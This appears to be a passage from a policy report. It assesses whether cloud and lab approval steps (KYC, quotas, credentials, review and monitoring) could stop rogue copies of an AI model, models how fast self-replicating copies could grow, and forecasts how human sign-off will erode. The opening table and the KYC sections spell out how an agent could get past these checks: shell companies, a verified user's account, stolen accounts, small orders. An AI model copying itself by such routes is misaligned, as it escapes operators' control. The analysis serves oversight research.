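The table below covers four copies of Llama 3 70B or a similar model. A company starts the first for its own service, with permission. A fraudster or an AI agent rents machines for the second under a false name or purpose. An agent at an AI laboratory starts the third on the laboratory's cluster without permission. A thief, who may also be an AI agent, starts the fourth on somebody else's machines. The answers are inferred from how each step works, not from tests.

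| Step | Authorized copy | Copy paid for under false pretences | Copy inside a laboratory | Copy on stolen machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and KYC check | No | Yes, if the provider sees through the disguise | No, because it needs no new account | No, because the account is the victim's |
| Credential | No | No, because it is genuine | Only if the agent's permissions exclude it | Not until the owner revokes it |
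| Quota | Limits the number | Often at first, if the default is zero | Limits the number to a team's share | Limits the number to the victim's unused quota |
| Written rules | Only if it breaks one | Rarely, because the customer sets most of them | Only if the company has a suitable rule | Only if the victim has blocked such machines |
| Scheduler | Can delay it | No, if the customer rents whole machines | Can delay it | Can delay it on a shared cluster |
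| Deployment pipeline | A reviewer may reject it | No, because the customer controls it | Rarely, because experiments can start directly | No, because the thief can bypass it |
| Access to the weights | No | Only if they are secret | Only if access within the company is narrow | Only if they are secret |
| Human sign-off | Possibly | Mainly for large orders or quota increases | Mainly for large training runs | Only if the thief needs more quota |
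| Monitoring and shutdown | No reason to | Later, if someone notices | Later, if someone notices | Later, often because of the bill |

A know-your-customer (KYC) check helps most against an AI copy running on compute rented under false pretences, and only if the check is hard to evade. A fraudster could use a shell company or pay a real person to open the account. An agent could also work under the account of a user who has passed the check. For example, Stripe's identity check for Cloudflare accounts gives investigators a name but doesn't establish that the person knows what the agent is running.

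On stolen machines, most of the steps check the victim instead of the thief. In a laboratory, the company is both the provider and the customer. Egan and Heim suggest applying their scheme to companies' own computers too, but an identity check would show only that the request came from the company's own staff or software. METR's finding that small rogue deployments were plausible at four AI companies concerns this part of the table.

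Quotas appear to be the most widely useful limit, because they apply even to someone who has a valid credential and gives a false reason for the request. They rarely prevent the first copy of an AI from running in an account that already uses accelerators, but they can keep the number of copies from reaching a hundred.

### Three days of review

The number of copies matters because copies can help to start more copies. If their number doubles every *d* days and someone needs *t* days to stop them, it grows by a factor of

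2^(t ÷ d)

If the number of copies doubles daily, it grows eightfold during a three-day review. The table starts with ten copies of Llama 3 70B, each running on two accelerators at $5 an hour.

| Time until someone stops them | Copies | Accelerators | Cost per day by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 10 | about 20 | $2,500 |
| 12 hours | 14 | 28 | $3,400 |
| 1 day | 20 | 40 | $4,800 |
| 3 days | 80 | 160 | $19,200 |
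| 9 days | 5,120 | 10,240 | $1.2 million |

Nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Those agents were not copying themselves, but the case shows that even a leading AI company can take that long to trace its agents' actions.

Daily doubling is an assumption, and nobody has observed AI systems growing at this rate outside tests. It also could not continue for long in one account, because the copies would run into a quota, a spending limit or a shortage of accelerators, probably well before they reached 10,000. After that, their number could grow only as fast as someone opened or stole more accounts.

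In the example, the copies keep running during the three-day review, so their number grows eightfold by the time it ends. If every new copy had to wait three days for approval before launch, the delay would instead protect the company by slowing growth. Ten copies would take at least three days to become 20, and there would still be only ten if the reviewer refused the request.

Provisioning used to be slow enough that reviewing it afterward could work. Suppose that buying and installing servers limited an AI's copies to doubling once every 30 days. During a three-day review, the number of copies would grow by a factor of 2^(3 ÷ 30), or about 7%. Software has removed most of that wait, so a review of the same length now ends after much more growth. Reviewers can catch up only if software also detects suspicious workloads and pauses them until a person has looked at them. Automatic pauses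 would sometimes interrupt an honest customer's service, so there is good reason to pause only new copies.

### How much of the check remains

The argument that providers are still a strong check is convincing for thousands of copies of a large model. Large models need accelerators, and a limited number of companies own most of them. A provider knows how many each customer is using and can switch them off. Supplying and paying for that many accelerators also leaves records, which the law probably allows a government to request.

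The argument is less convincing when an AI makes only a few copies of itself. Seferis and Fist's assumption that fewer than ten providers matter is about training the largest models. Many more companies can supply two H100s, and if one refuses, the customer can try another. No provider would have an obvious reason to suspect such a small order.

For the most part, people at cloud providers never approved individual machines, so automation has arguably changed little. None of the KYC proposals would require anyone to approve each machine. Egan and Heim want the provider to check the customer once and then monitor the customer's total compute use.

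Compute-based checks on AI reproduction partly depend on sales teams noticing large orders. Software now handles some reservations of hundreds of accelerators, some quota increases and some account openings, which were the points where a person was most likely to ask a question. This removes only part of the human scrutiny, because the largest orders still require negotiation.

Automation could strengthen the check on customers. Software can add up a customer's use across every region in seconds, which no salesperson could do, and can apply the same identity check at any hour. Whether automation strengthens the check depends on what the provider programs the software to detect. AWS's automatic quota increases, for example, could respond to a growing number of AI copies by raising the limit.

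The most serious objection is that the check fails when nobody verifies the customer's identity or when no provider is involved. Stolen accounts, such as those hijacked by cryptominers, are the clearest example of the first problem. Light identity checks for everyone who rents an accelerator would make false names harder to use, but would probably also make stolen accounts more attractive. These checks would therefore need better credential protection and faster detection of stolen accounts alongside them.

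Smaller models are easier to run without a cloud provider. Many home computers can hold a compressed model with 8 billion parameters. Anthropic examined this possibility in an October 2026 study of small models on household devices. A model this size is much less capable than the largest ones, but the computer's owner can start it without an account, a quota or anyone's approval.

The objection is therefore strongest for small numbers of copies and for downloadable models. A thousand copies of a leading model would still need a data center, and its developer can make copying harder by keeping the weights secret. Meta gave up that option for Llama 3 70B when it released the weights.

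## Forecasts for each approval step

Human approval is becoming a formality decades earlier for some decisions than for others, so no single year will mark the change. Cloud providers stopped approving ordinary machines one by one in 2006, but a utility still decides whether a new data center gets electricity.

Human approval can lose its effect in two ways. A company can remove the step, as Google did when Autopilot took over memory limits, and the change is visible in the company's rules. Or the company can keep the step while approvers accept requests without reading them. The rules then stay the same, and only a test with planted requests would expose the problem. Most published forecasts concern what companies will officially let software do, so they could miss this second case.

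### Self-managing computers since 2001

In October 2001, IBM began a campaign for "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that keeps people breathing without conscious effort. eWeek's *IBM Pushes Autonomic Computing* described the goal as systems that need little or no human interaction. Ganek and Corbi, in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, quote an IBM executive who told a conference that November that when such a system needs more computing power, "it just goes and gets it".

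IBM's reasons sound familiar. Companies ran systems with thousands of settings, skilled administrators were scarce, and operators' mistakes caused about 40% of outages. Ganek and Corbi, writing in 2003, described five levels of progress:

1. Staff manage each part of the system separately.
2. Tools gather the information onto fewer screens, and staff analyze it and act.
3. Software recommends actions, and staff approve and start them.
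4. Software acts by itself to meet agreed service targets.
5. Business policies govern the whole system, and people monitor the results or change the goals.

"The Dawning of the Autonomic Computing Era" (2003) predicted that companies would move from the third level, where software recommends actions and staff approve them, to the fourth, where software acts on its own, as people became comfortable with the software's advice. More than 20 years later, AWS's DevOps Agent is still between those two levels.

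Progress was slow from the start. Dave Bartlett, who had spent five years advising large companies on self-managing technology for IBM, told Computerworld that IT systems were still too complex to manage. He continued to see the technology as the solution.

In 2011, an analyst at the research firm Forrester coined the term "NoOps", short for "no operations". According to InfoQ's *NoOps* (2012), Forrester's report described operations staff building better automated tools for developers, which is roughly what happened. Many people instead took the term to mean that companies would no longer need operations staff, which did not come true. Data Center Knowledge's *NoOps* (2022) called that idea a pipe dream, though one that was slowly getting closer. Reviewing its own cloud predictions for 2011, Forrester (2011) concluded that markets generally move much more slowly than people would like.

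For physical work, Gartner (2021), a research firm that sells advice to technology executives, boldly predicted that half of cloud data centers would use advanced robots with AI by 2025. That date has passed, but nobody seems to have published a count that shows whether the prediction came true.

IBM was right about some tasks. Autoscalers and cooling systems now work at IBM's fourth level of automation because engineers can give them a numerical target and a safe range. Diagnosing unfamiliar faults was much harder to automate, since somebody had to read the logs and work out what had gone wrong. AI agents can now do part of that work, so the slow progress since 2001 justifies moving the forecast dates back a few years, but not dismissing the forecasts.

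### What forecasters expect now

Gartner made the boldest relevant forecast in a December 2025 report. According to Itential's *Gartner Predicts 2026*, Gartner expects the share of IT operations workflows with a human in the loop to fall from 95% in 2025 to 40% in 2028. Itential sells software that controls what agents may change, so it benefits if customers believe the forecast. Only Gartner's clients can read the full report, so others can't easily check what counts as a workflow or where the 95% comes from. Itential's page includes Gartner's notice that Gartner publications are opinions, not statements of fact.

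A fall of 55 percentage points in three years is about 18 points a year. At half that rate, people would still be in the loop in about 68% of workflows in 2028, and the share would fall to 40% in 2031.

The same report predicts that 70% of enterprises will use agents in infrastructure operations by 2029, up from less than 5% in 2025. *93% of IT Ops teams have moved beyond planning*, a marketing page for Hewlett Packard Enterprise's OpsRamp software, says that 93% of teams already have agents in pilots or production, and describes an imagined future in which agents are in charge of IT operations in 2029. The two firms almost certainly define "agent", or what counts as using one, differently.

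Gartner also told a conference in Mumbai in June that agents would be part of 60% of IT operations tools by 2028, according to FinTech BizNews' *AI Agents Will Be Applied In 60% Of All IT Operations Tools* (2026). This has little bearing on approval, because an agent in a tool might only give advice. Gartner (2026) was more specific in April, when it forecast that disruption would come first in work that needs many approvals and depends on timing, with authority passing to agents that act within set policies.

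Managers surveyed in 2025 were more cautious. In a July survey by Gartner (2025), more than 700 chief information officers expected AI alone to do 25% of IT work by 2030, and people using AI to do the other 75%. In another survey by Gartner (2025), three-quarters of 360 managers of business software were at least piloting some kind of AI agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones.

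Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 senior managers and executives in August and September 2025. It found that 23% of their companies used agents at least moderately, and 74% expected to within two years, or by about autumn 2027. Only 21% reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte sells advice on adopting and governing AI, and its respondents were directly involved in their companies' AI projects, so both had reasons to expect rapid growth. A quarter had put at least 40% of their AI experiments into production, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months, which also suggests optimism. Deloitte warns that projects planned for three months can take 18.

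Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 infrastructure and operations leaders in late 2025 and found that 28% of AI projects fully succeeded and 20% failed outright. Failures were most common in automatic repair, "self-healing" infrastructure and workflows run by agents, which are close to what IBM promised in 2001. Agents have improved since the survey, but most companies will probably remember these failures when deciding how much to let an agent do. Mint quotes a Gartner analyst who thinks AWS's approach of setting limits for agents can help produce returns, though perhaps not until 2028.

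AI companies have their own targets for automating AI research. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". OpenAI's September post on research acceleration gives March 2028 as its target. Such targets help the companies attract investors and staff, but the companies also control much of the work needed to meet them. OpenAI says it has already built its research "intern". The targets don't specify who would approve the automated researcher's experiments.

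### Staff cuts, incidents and liability

In October, Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programs and leads security at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* reports that budget cuts had left the department without enough staff and contractors to do it. He wanted agents to do the work and then report back, but only with minimal permissions and on networks the agency had analyzed and was continuously monitoring.

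At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop, saying that anyone who gives a child a gun is responsible for the consequences. His point differs from the other official's, because an agency can be fully responsible for its AI agents and still have nobody free to review what they do.

The amount of work to review is growing quickly. Gartner (2026) forecasts that spending on agent software will more than quadruple, from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $376.3 billion in 2027. If agents' actions increase as fast as spending, a company would need over four times as many reviewers to give each action the same attention. Gartner doesn't expect staff cuts alone to produce returns, and predicts that autonomous business will create more work for people in the long term. That work may involve setting rules and watching agents instead of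 approving actions. A former telecoms executive interviewed by Deloitte expected agents to create extra work at first, mostly in monitoring their performance.

Writing for IBM, Ross (2026) argues in *From infrastructure as code to autonomous infrastructure operations* that manual workflows can't match the pace of autonomous changes. IBM has argued before that people can't keep up, and in 2001 it presented automation as the cure for complexity. Ross now warns that agents without proper controls could create a new layer of complexity, and recommends IBM's products for the problem.

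Incidents push companies to restrict agents. Amazon added peer review after its Kiro outage, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after incidents this year. In May, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would demote or shut down autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discovered only after something went wrong. This prediction and Gartner's forecast of far fewer workflows with a human in the loop could both be right if companies restrict agents in some jobs and free them in others.

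However, an incident can lead a company to restore the approval step without making it effective. Gartner warns that when people must approve every action, the quality of their review can decline under time pressure or fatigue and create "a false sense of safety". Liability also encourages sign-off without careful review, because after an outage a company can point to a signature as evidence that it took care, even if the signer read nothing. Insurers could make sign-off a condition of cover, much as many already require stronger login checks for cyber insurance. They could easily confirm that somebody signed, but would struggle to find out how carefully that person read the request.

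### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Developers must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

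None of this requires a person to approve each action, except with AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a company could comply by having a trained employee who watches the system and can stop it, which AWS would call being "on the loop".

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud services and data centers. But the Act's recitals, which explain how to read its rules, describe a safety component narrowly, as a system that directly protects the physical infrastructure, or people and property, and that the infrastructure can function without. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center. Systems used only for cybersecurity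 don't count.

An agent that raises the number of copies of Llama 3 70B from 6 to 600 therefore probably falls outside Article 14, as does one that requests quota or restarts a payment service. An AI system that controls cooling is harder to classify. It protects machines from overheating, but it may not count as a safety component because a data center cannot run without cooling.

The rules for these high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. AI systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly, which gives vendors some reason to release products before the deadline. So Article 14 does not yet protect any approval step in a data center, and it will protect few after 2027.

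### Estimates for seven steps

The percentages in the table's last column are this report's own estimates, judged from the evidence so far. Each is the chance that the sign in the third column becomes normal during the stated period at the large providers or companies that take the step.

| Step | Position in December 2026 | Sign that approval no longer decides anything | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
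| Renting a few machines | Software decides, within the quota | Nobody at the provider reads an ordinary order | Already normal; 95% that it stays so through 2030 |
| Raising a quota | Software decides small increases, and staff decide many large ones | New customers get their first accelerators within minutes, and staff see only appeals | 65%, 2027–2029 |
| Issuing a credential | People set most permissions, and software issues the tokens | Software grants most new permissions, or approvers accept planted requests for excessive ones | 70%, 2027–2029 |
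| Changing live infrastructure | AWS's agent needs approval for each change; some companies automate routine repairs | Agents make most routine repairs without approval, or approvers accept most planted harmful changes | 60%, 2028–2031 |
| Launching an experiment | Agents at AI companies appear to start many jobs within a researcher's share | Most jobs start without a person having read the request | 85%, by the end of 2027 |
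| Starting a frontier training run | Company leaders decide | Leaders adopt AI-written plans almost unchanged for several runs in a row | 15%, 2028–2031 |
| Building a data center | Executives, local authorities and utilities decide | Projects routinely go ahead whatever these bodies decide | 3%, 2027–2031 |

The first estimate is so high because even the proposed know-your-customer laws would not bring back approval for each machine.

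The quota forecast is least certain for a new customer's first accelerators, because unpaid bills, stolen accounts and scarce hardware give AWS reasons to keep a person involved. This estimate is also the easiest to check, because anyone can open a new account, request two accelerators and time the response.

Human approval of credentials will probably change sooner than approval of changes to live infrastructure, because a bad permission often causes no visible trouble until somebody uses it. More than half of the organizations in the Palo Alto Networks survey already could not enforce least privilege effectively for service accounts. NIST's principles would make it easier to trace an agent to whoever launched it, but a company can do that without having reviewed the agent's permissions. A company could test its approvers by planting a request like the one in Anthropic's billing-access case.

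The range for live infrastructure assumes that change happens at between half of Gartner's pace and its full pace. Autonomic computing's history and the failures in self-healing projects are reasons to expect the later years, while AWS's encouragement to stop approving single actions is a reason to expect the earlier ones. Approval could also become ineffective before companies abolish it, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers refused. The estimate covers routine repairs such as restarts and rollbacks. For deletions and changes to access rights, 20% over the same period seems more reasonable, since AWS's agent refuses to delete resources even when an operator approves. A major cloud-provider outage traced to an agent could delay all of this by a year or more.

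The estimate for experiments is high because nobody could read the requests of the 30,000 agents working at once on Anthropic's platform, although not all of them run experiments. A published permission list requiring approval for small jobs would be a good reason to lower the estimate if records also showed that people sometimes refused.

For approval of a frontier training run to become a formality, AI systems would have to be able to plan the run, and leaders would have to stop changing the plans. If the chance of the first by 2031 is 60%, and the chance of the second is then 25%, the combined chance is

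0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15

or 15%. The 25% is the less certain number. Analysts in the experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues mostly followed an agent's advice on method, but they had far less to lose than a company's leaders. The survey that Chan and colleagues propose on high-stakes decisions would give early warning if it showed leaders adopting AI recommendations with fewer and fewer changes.

AI may soon write most applications for new data centers, and perhaps some of the authorities' assessments of them. But a utility without spare capacity has to refuse or delay a grid connection even if it finds no fault in the application.
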